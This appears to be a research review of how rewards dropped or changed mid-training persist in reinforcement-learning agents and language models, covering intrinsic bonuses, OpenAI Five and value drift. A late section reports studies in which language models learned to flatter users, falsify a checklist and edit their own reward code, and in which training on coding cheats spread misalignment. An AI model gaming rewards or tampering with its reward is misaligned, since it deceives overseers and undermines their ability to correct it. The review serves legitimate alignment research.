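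An agent that planned perfectly would ignore a bonus that a later deduction always cancels, just as it would ignore the added rewards in the lever experiment. Forbes and colleagues rely on the agent learning about the immediate bonuses well before it learns about the deduction. They also subtract the average bonus from each one. Otherwise the agent may learn that the early part of an episode is good and the end is bad, even when the goal is at the end.

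Their generalisation, in *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation*, lets the deduction come at any time. A matching rule specifies when the algorithm takes back each bonus, and it has to satisfy two conditions: it takes back every bonus exactly once in total, and never before paying it. With a delay of $D$ steps, the reward in the middle of an episode is

$$F'_t = F_t - \gamma^{-D}F_{t-D}$$

and the last step settles whatever is outstanding. Every potential-based reward that preserves the best policies can be written in this form.

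The DoorKey results for the setting in which dawdling pays most often are:

| Treatment of the bonus | Training steps to converge | Steps to reach the goal |
|---|---|---|
| No bonus | Never | – |
| Plain bonus | 6.07 million | 62.0 |
| Deducted at the end, average removed | 1.26 million | 51.2 |
| Deducted at the end, average kept | Never | – |
| Deducted after ten steps, average removed | 1.19 million | 38.0 |
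| Deducted after one step, average removed | 1.67 million | 37.5 |
| Deducted after one step, average kept | 5.86 million | 35.7 |

Deducting the bonus within a few steps removed nearly all the dawdling, while deducting it at the end removed less than half, even though the theorem covers both. The theorem is about the best policy, and an agent that has only partly learned about the final deduction can still fall short of that policy. Forbes and colleagues report the spread between parallel copies of the game within a run, which doesn't show how much a repeated run would differ.

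Where the bonus was too small to make delaying worthwhile, the deduction at the end slowed learning from 1.46 to 1.67 million steps. Forbes and colleagues suggest that in an easy environment the agent may discover the deduction before it finishes exploring.

Another experiment used a grid with a cliff along one edge, with ten runs per method. RND distracted the agent so much that it never reached the goal, while an agent given the converted bonus with the average removed did as well as one with no bonus. When the cliff was fifty squares long, the converted bonus led to better results than no bonus, but no agent learned a stable way across.

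### When the deduction explodes

Forbes, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping*, found that these conversions failed on Montezuma's Revenge with RND. Deducting the bonuses at the end of the episode did worst, because the deduction is scaled by a multiplier that grows exponentially with episode length. In DoorKey, with at most 640 steps and a discount factor of 0.995, the largest multiplier is about 25. In Montezuma's Revenge, with up to 4,500 steps and a factor of 0.99, it is about $10^{19}$. With penalties that large, the agent learned almost immediately to stand still and never scored a point. Deducting each bonus one step later avoided the exponential growth but still scored significantly below plain RND.

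They also tested the simplest remedy, shrinking the bonus on a fixed schedule. Policy-invariant explicit shaping, which Behboudian and colleagues proposed in 2022, lowers the weight of the added reward linearly to zero. In this test the weight reached zero halfway through training, leaving only the task reward after that. The agent did well at first, but its score fell rapidly as the weight approached zero and never recovered. It finished below the agent that kept its bonus, though the difference just missed statistical significance ($p=0.059$).

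This is awkward for the final-objective view, because the run ended on exactly the objective its developers wanted and scored worse on it than the intermediate policy had. The second half was probably too short, or the task reward too sparse to learn from. If so, the final loss alone was a poor guide to the policy the run would end with.

Their own method, ADOPS, keeps paying the bonus and corrects it only where it would change the ranking of actions. Two critic networks estimate values for the task reward ($E$) and the bonus ($I$) separately. Let $V$ be the value of the current policy in a state and $Q$ the value of a particular action there. With the bonus included, the action falls short of the policy's average by

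$$G = (V_E+V_I) - \big(Q_E + F + \gamma V_I(s')\big)$$

and the algorithm adds to the bonus

$$F_2 = \begin{cases}\min(0,\;G-\epsilon) & \text{if } Q_E<V_E\\ \max(0,\;G) & \text{if } Q_E\ge V_E\end{cases}$$

where $\epsilon$ is a tiny positive number. Suppose the policy's value is 10 for the task and 2 for bonuses, and an action is worth 9 for the task, pays a bonus of 2 and leads to further bonuses worth 1.5. The total of 12.5 makes a poor action look better than the average of 12, so the algorithm cuts its bonus from 2 to just under 1.5. Had the bonus been 1, the total would have been 11.5 and the algorithm would have left it alone.

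Unlike the earlier conversions, this one lets the total bonus depend on what the agent does, which is sometimes harmless. For example, a bonus equal to the task reward doubles the reward at every step and leaves the best policy unchanged, but a potential-based conversion would cancel it.

The proof uses the true values of the current policy and assumes that training never settles on a policy that could be improved by changing one action in one state. In practice, the critics' estimates are poor early in training, before the agent has found any reward, so Forbes and colleagues tested a variant that phases in the correction from zero to full strength.

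With 20 runs per method, every version of ADOPS scored higher than the decayed bonus by a wide margin ($p<0.0001$). The phased version also scored higher than plain RND ($p=0.038$), but this is modest evidence because three versions were compared with RND on one game. The phased version learned faster when it started with half the usual bonus. This suggests that the standard RND weight is too high for this game, and that the decayed bonus did well early partly because its weight passed through better values as it fell.

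### Bonuses for language models

With language models, it is harder to tell whether an answer is new, because long answers rarely repeat word for word. If every distinct text counted as new, almost every long answer would keep earning the full bonus. The coin-flipping network in *Count Counts* gives a new answer a smaller bonus only if it treats that answer as similar to earlier ones. How quickly the bonus fades therefore depends on what the network has learned to treat as similar, so a developer can't read the rate off a schedule.

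Dai, Song and colleagues (2025), in *CDE*, base bonuses on two other signals. The first is the answer's perplexity, which measures how improbable its words were under the model. The second is the disagreement among several value estimates, which they relate to count bonuses. They report a gain of about three points on AIME, a mathematics competition, over the same training without the bonuses. The perplexity bonus behaves more like an entropy bonus than a count bonus. It disappears only if the model becomes nearly certain of every word, so a developer who wants the run to end on correctness alone has to lower the bonus's weight.

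Many of these runs compare several answers to the same question, so a bonus that is equal for all of them cancels out and only differences in novelty have any effect. Those differences can still reduce accuracy. Suppose a correct answer earns 1, a familiar method is always right, and an unfamiliar method is right 80% of the time and earns a bonus of 0.3 each time. The unfamiliar method then averages 1.1, so training favors it despite its errors. The familiar method becomes the better choice again once the bonus drops below 0.2. This happens without intervention if the bonus fades enough with use. Otherwise, the unfamiliar method keeps the higher reward until the developer cuts the bonus's weight by more than a third.

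## Whether a policy keeps what it learned under an objective later dropped

When developers remove a bonus from the loss, whatever the network learned from it stays until later training changes it. Two policies can therefore earn the same final reward even though one still behaves, in some situations, in ways the dropped bonus rewarded. Comparing their scores would not reveal this difference.

A last stage erases an earlier lesson most reliably when the final reward opposes it. Suppose a policy chooses between actions A and B in each of two situations. The early reward pays 1 for A in both. The final reward pays 1 for B in the first situation and pays the same for either action in the second. With exact policy gradients, the log-odds of A, written $\ell$, change at a rate of $p(1-p)$ times A's advantage in reward, where $p$ is the probability of A. Moving from an even split to log-odds $\ell$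 then takes a time of

$$T(\ell) = 2\ell + e^{\ell} - e^{-\ell}$$

The policy takes about 158 units of time to reach log-odds of 5, where it picks A 99.3% of the time. In the first situation, it needs about 158 units after the switch to return to an even split, and 158 more to prefer B as strongly. If the last stage is shorter than the early one, the policy still prefers A, which is no longer rewarded. In the second situation, the gradient is zero, so the policy keeps choosing A 99.3% of the time however long the last stage lasts.

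As in the earlier example of tied answers, an entropy bonus in the final loss would slowly push the policy in the second situation back towards an even split, while a KL penalty towards the early-stage model would hold it at 99.3%.

### OpenAI Five's changing rewards

*Dota 2* is a video game in which two teams of five heroes fight until one destroys the other's base. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman et al., 2019) describes OpenAI Five, an agent that learned the game with PPO by playing against itself. It trained from June 2018 to April 2019, beat the world champions, and then won 99.4% of 7,257 games against the public. It was rewarded for winning and, in smaller amounts, for things like gold, kills and damage to buildings.

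The developers changed two parts of this reward during the run. One was team spirit, $\tau$, which sets how far the heroes share their rewards. If $\rho_i$ is what hero $i$ earns and $\bar\rho$ is the team's average, the hero receives

$$r_i = (1-\tau)\rho_i + \tau\bar\rho$$

Team spirit rose from 0.3 to 1.0, the value at which all five heroes receive the same reward. The developers cared about the value 1.0 throughout, but lower values early in training gave each hero a clearer signal about its own actions.

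The two ends of this schedule recommend different actions. Suppose a hero can take a payment worth 1 or leave a teammate to collect one worth $g$. Taking it gives the hero $1-0.8\tau$, and leaving it gives $g\tau/5$, so leaving it is better only if

$$g > \frac{5}{\tau} - 4$$

At a team spirit of 0.3, the teammate's reward has to be 12.7 times as large. At 0.8 it has to be 2.25 times as large, and at 1.0 it only has to be larger.

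The other change lengthened the time horizon, which sets how quickly future rewards lose value, from 60 seconds to 840. A reward five minutes away counts for 0.7% of its value at the shorter horizon and 70% at the longer one, so the early loss favoured quick gains over saving for later.

Early in training, the agent favoured large group fights over gathering resources. Berner and colleagues write that its play later moved closer to that of humans but kept many of its early characteristics, and the final agent still relied heavily on group battles. This habit could be left over from training with the short horizon, but it could equally be good play for five heroes who coordinate perfectly, and it evidently won games. Berner and colleagues consider the agent's style hard to analyse rigorously, and they don't compare it with the style of an agent trained on a long horizon from the start.

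A policy can also keep a lesson after it has improved enough not to need it. Roshan is a powerful monster that stays in one place on the map. Early agents were no match for it, and by the time they were strong enough to win, they would already have learned never to go near it. The lesson can persist even if the reward never changes, because the policy no longer tries the action. The developers randomised Roshan's health during training so that it was sometimes easy to kill.

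### What Rerun can show

After the match against the champions, the developers trained a second agent, Rerun, from scratch. It used the final version of the game and the final network design, but it did not start with the final reward settings:

| | OpenAI Five | Rerun |
|---|---|---|
| Team spirit | 0.3 to 1.0 | 0.3 to 0.8 |
| Time horizon | 60 to 840 seconds | 180 to 360 seconds |
| Entropy coefficient | 0.01 to 0.001 | 0.01 to 0.001 |
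| Computation (petaflop/s-days) | about 770 | about 150 |
| Major changes to the game, inputs or network | Over twenty | None |

Rerun won over 98% of its games against the final OpenAI Five after training with about a fifth of the computation. The developers stopped Rerun before team spirit and the horizon had reached their planned values, so OpenAI Five was the weaker agent even though its last loss was closer to what the developers wanted. Berner and colleagues say that OpenAI Five had levelled off. The paper gives both June 12 and July 12, 2019 as Rerun's end date, but only the later one fits the statement that Rerun took two months.

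This is good evidence that something in the first run's history held it back, but it doesn't identify the early reward as the cause. The first run also went through new versions of the game, a doubling of its main layer, and large swings in the learning rate, some of which the developers made in the last days before a tournament. Both runs began with a team spirit of 0.3, so neither shows what happens without an early selfish stage. There was only one run of each kind, and the comparison measures only who wins, so it doesn't show what the heroes do when their own interest conflicts with the team's.

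The paper's appendix describes a leftover that is easier to trace. For a short period, the developers chose team spirit at random from four values in each game and gave the network an input indicating which value applied. They later dropped the idea, but they could not easily remove the 128 parameters behind the input, so they fixed it at one entry. When a developer later set those parameters to zero, the agent beat the unaltered version about 55% of the time. Random changes to the same parameters always made the agent worse. Berner and colleagues suspect that training missed this improvement because the shaped reward was about the same either way, but they don't know why zero should be special. The leftover parameters therefore made the agent lose more games, but nobody showed that they made the heroes more selfish.

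The early reward can also affect which skills a policy acquires. When Rerun's developers made every item available from the start, the Divine Rapier could make the agents play worse and worse. With the item banned, their rating kept improving. The first agent had encountered the Rapier only after team spirit reached 1.0. Anyone can pick up the Rapier when its owner dies, which may make rewards too variable to predict. The developers did not test this explanation.

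### Early data that later data cannot undo

Nikishin, Schwarzer and colleagues (2022) show in *The Primacy Bias in Deep Reinforcement Learning* that early training can damage the rest of a run even when the reward stays the same. They trained soft actor-critic to make a simulated four-legged robot run. In one condition, they collected 100 transitions, updated the networks 100,000 times on them, and then resumed normal training. The agent had not recovered after almost a million new transitions. They call this tendency to overfit early experience primacy bias.

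In a second experiment, an agent that made nine updates per step performed poorly. A newly initialised agent given the first agent's stored experience improved quickly and approached the best possible performance. The data had therefore been adequate, but the first agent's network could no longer learn from them.

Their remedy is to periodically re-initialise the network's last layers, or the whole network if it is small, while keeping the stored experience. On 26 Atari games, this raised the average of the middle half of the scores from 0.38 to 0.48, with confidence intervals that don't overlap. It also raised the scores of two algorithms for simulated robots, from 501 to 656 and from 569 to 762, though the confidence intervals for the first algorithm overlap.

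These results are about returns, and the reward stayed the same throughout each experiment, so the damaged agent was failing at its only goal rather than pursuing an earlier one. But the mechanism would matter in a run whose reward does change, because a network that can't learn from new data will tend to keep its existing behaviour even if that behaviour no longer earns reward.

Loss of plasticity is the broader term for a network's declining ability to learn. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) lists three mechanisms that Lyle and colleagues identified, which need not occur together: units that stop responding, growing weights, and internal features that collapse onto fewer dimensions. The first can happen to a common type of unit that outputs its input if it is positive and zero otherwise. If training pushes the input below zero for every example, the unit's output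 and gradient are both zero, and gradient descent can't make it respond again.

In *Beyond Single-Model Optimization*, Lillo and Cheney (2026) distinguish loss of plasticity from catastrophic forgetting, in which new training overwrites old skills. An agent can suffer from both, which leaves it bad at the old task and slow to learn the new one. Lillo and Cheney add that even a policy that still performs well on its original task may be a poor starting point for learning another, so they store many variants of each policy.

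Recent work extends primacy bias to language models, where pretraining is the early experience. In *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training*, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) study reinforcement learning in which a checker marks each answer right or wrong. They began with a small image classifier because they could control its whole training history. They pretrained it on handwritten digits, with the most common digit about 16 times as frequent as the rarest, and then rewarded it for correct labels.

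The experiment measured coverage, the chance that at least one of several attempts is right. Coverage can fall while accuracy rises. For example, if training changes a model's success rates on two problems from 50% and 10% to 90% and 1%, average accuracy rises from 30% to 45.5%, but average coverage over 16 attempts falls from 91% to 57%. In the experiment, coverage shrank in the pretrained classifier but not in one that started from random parameters. More skewed pretraining also delayed learning on the rare digits and left more of the parameters unchanged.

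Nguyen and colleagues then found that language models often stay close to their starting point in a specific sense. If $\theta_0$ are the pretrained parameters and $f_\theta(x)$ is the model's output, then after reinforcement learning

$$f_\theta(x) \approx f_{\theta_0}(x) + \nabla_\theta f_{\theta_0}(x)\,(\theta-\theta_0)$$

Reinforcement learning barely changes the model's internal features and mostly changes how the model uses them, so features that formed under the pretraining loss survive after that loss is replaced. The same features can serve many rewards, so their survival doesn't mean the model has kept an aim.

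### Values from an earlier stage of training

*Value Drifts* (Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to measuring dispositions. Developers usually train a language model first on example answers (supervised fine-tuning) and then on pairs of answers in which people preferred one to the other (preference optimisation). The second stage drops the loss used in the first. At many points in both stages, Bhatia and colleagues asked models 550 questions on 11 contested topics, sampled five answers to each, and used another model to classify each answer's stance as supporting, neutral or opposed.

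The first stage set the models' stances quickly. Fine-tuning a model of 3 billion parameters on real conversations raised its probability of a neutral answer about immigration by 0.38, mostly within the first tenth of the training steps. Fine-tuning on a different set of examples left that probability almost unchanged and raised the probability of a supportive answer by 0.15. Preference optimisation then changed the stances less, and Bhatia and colleagues conclude that it rarely realigns them.

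Their figures vary more than that conclusion suggests. Support for action on climate change rose by 0.27 under SIMPO, 0.20 under PPO, and only 0.01 under DPO, the three preference methods they compared. PPO and DPO both tie the model to the fine-tuned model, but SIMPO does not. SIMPO also shifted support and neutrality the most on immigration. Some of the persistence may therefore come from a term in the second loss rather than from the network's own resistance to change.

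The stronger explanation for the persistence is that the second loss did not favour any stance. In a standard preference dataset, the preferred and rejected answers expressed nearly identical values, so training on them gave little incentive to change a stance. When Bhatia and colleagues made the two answers differ clearly in values, preference optimisation could reshape the model's stances. This matches the two-situation calculation, in which a preference survives where the final reward favours neither option.

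### Retraining a model that learned to cheat

In *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (2024), Denison, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic tested more directly whether behavior outlasts the reward that taught it. They trained language models on a series of tasks with faulty rewards that the models could exploit, first by flattering users and later by more serious cheating, such as falsifying a checklist. They then gave the models a task that, unlike any in training, let them edit the code that computed their reward. The models did so in a small proportion of attempts. Retraining them not to cheat on the early tasks made this tampering less common but did not eliminate it.

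The retraining reward penalized cheating only on the early tasks, so the remaining tampering could reflect a preference that retraining never tested. It could also have come from the later tasks, which the retraining did not cover. The experiment supports the claim that correcting part of a learned pattern need not correct the rest. It is weaker evidence that the models kept an aim from the first reward, and tampering was rare even before retraining.

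Later work limits how far one can generalise from it. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), OpenAI researchers trained GPT-4o on examples of cheating on coding tasks. The model then showed some misaligned behaviour, including on tests of deception, but scored 0% on their main measure of misalignment. Training on cheating also increased the activity of an internal feature that they associate with a toxic persona. The researchers measured how far a rewarded habit spreads to other behaviour, but these tests do not show whether the habit persists after the reward is removed.

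Later training sometimes overrides what a model learned earlier. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) reports that first training models on about 56,000 synthetic documents that presented cheating on rewards as compatible with good behaviour did not prevent wider misalignment once the models learned to cheat.

### Forgetting

Developers often train models as if later training will overwrite earlier behaviour. OpenAI Five played a fifth of its games against past versions of itself because an agent that faces only its latest version can forget how to beat other strategies. *Continual Learning in Transition* (2026) warns that each round of post-training risks eroding what earlier rounds established. It cites InstructGPT, an early model trained on human preferences, whose developers mixed gradients from the pretraining loss into the later stage to protect abilities learned in pretraining.

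Nguyen and colleagues observed this overwriting when they trained the pretrained classifier mainly on rare digits. Coverage rose at first, but with longer training the loss on common digits climbed steadily and coverage fell. The pretraining that had slowed learning at the start was gradually lost. They suggest that this explains why long reinforcement learning helps language models on unfamiliar tasks and can hurt them on familiar ones. The recency effect that Zhu and colleagues found in curricula is related, though it concerns scores.

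Shared parameters can make a policy lose what it learned even when no reward opposes it. Suppose that, in the earlier policy with two situations, the log-odds of A in each situation are the sum of a shared parameter and one specific to that situation. After the early stage, both log-odds are 5. Training on the final reward then moves the first situation's log-odds from 5 to −5. The shared parameter supplies half of that change, so the second situation's log-odds fall from 5 to 0. The policy now picks A there only half the time, although the final reward never favoured B in that situation.

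Forgetting is thus evidence against lasting aims only where the later training overlaps with the earlier behaviour. A last stage that covers every kind of situation should remove most traces of a dropped reward, while a narrow one may remove only some. The first task does not always fade, either. In 288 runs on traffic forecasting, Li, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *What Is the Influence of Task Order in Continual Learning?*, traced at least 90% of the effect of task order on two standard measures to which task came first.

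### Testing where the two rewards disagree

Testing this requires situations where the dropped reward and the final reward favor different actions. Team spirit would suit such a test well. One group of agents would train at 0.3 and then at 1.0, and another at 1.0 throughout. Researchers would then let heroes choose between a reward for themselves and one of varying size for a teammate, and record the ratio of the teammate's reward to their own at which they switch. An agent that acts only on the final reward should switch at a ratio of about 1. If the first group switches at 3, it behaves as if team spirit were about 0.7, which is a measurable effect of the early stage.

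The test should include choices that appeared in the last stage and choices that did not. If a difference appeared only in choices missing from the last stage, training in that stage would never have had a chance to correct it. A difference that persisted in familiar choices after a long last stage would be much stronger evidence that the early reward has lasting effects. Researchers would have to repeat the test as the last stage continues.

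A further control, modelled on the buffer experiment of Nikishin and colleagues, could train a fresh network on the first group's stored experience, with every reward recomputed at a team spirit of 1.0. If the fresh network also favours individual rewards, it learned that preference from the data; otherwise, the preference was stored in the old network's parameters.

With language models, the early reward could favour agreeing with the user and the final one could reward only correct answers. The test questions would then include a user's mistaken opinion. Sampling several answers at many points in training, as *Value Drifts* does, would show whether the agreement fades or levels off. Runs should also differ in random seed, as in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026), which repeats each of five training paths with two more seeds. Rare behaviour needs large samples.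 If a model tampers with its reward once in a thousand attempts, researchers need about 3,000 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

Even a clear trace could be a habit rather than an aim. A hero might pick up gold because it has always done so, or because it seeks private gain and would find new ways to get it. To tell these apart, researchers could add a source of private gain that was absent from both training stages and that hurts the team more than it helps the hero. A habit tied to familiar objects would not lead the hero to it, but an aim carried over from the early reward might. The agents trained at 1.0 throughout would show how often a hero uses the new source out of curiosity or by mistake.
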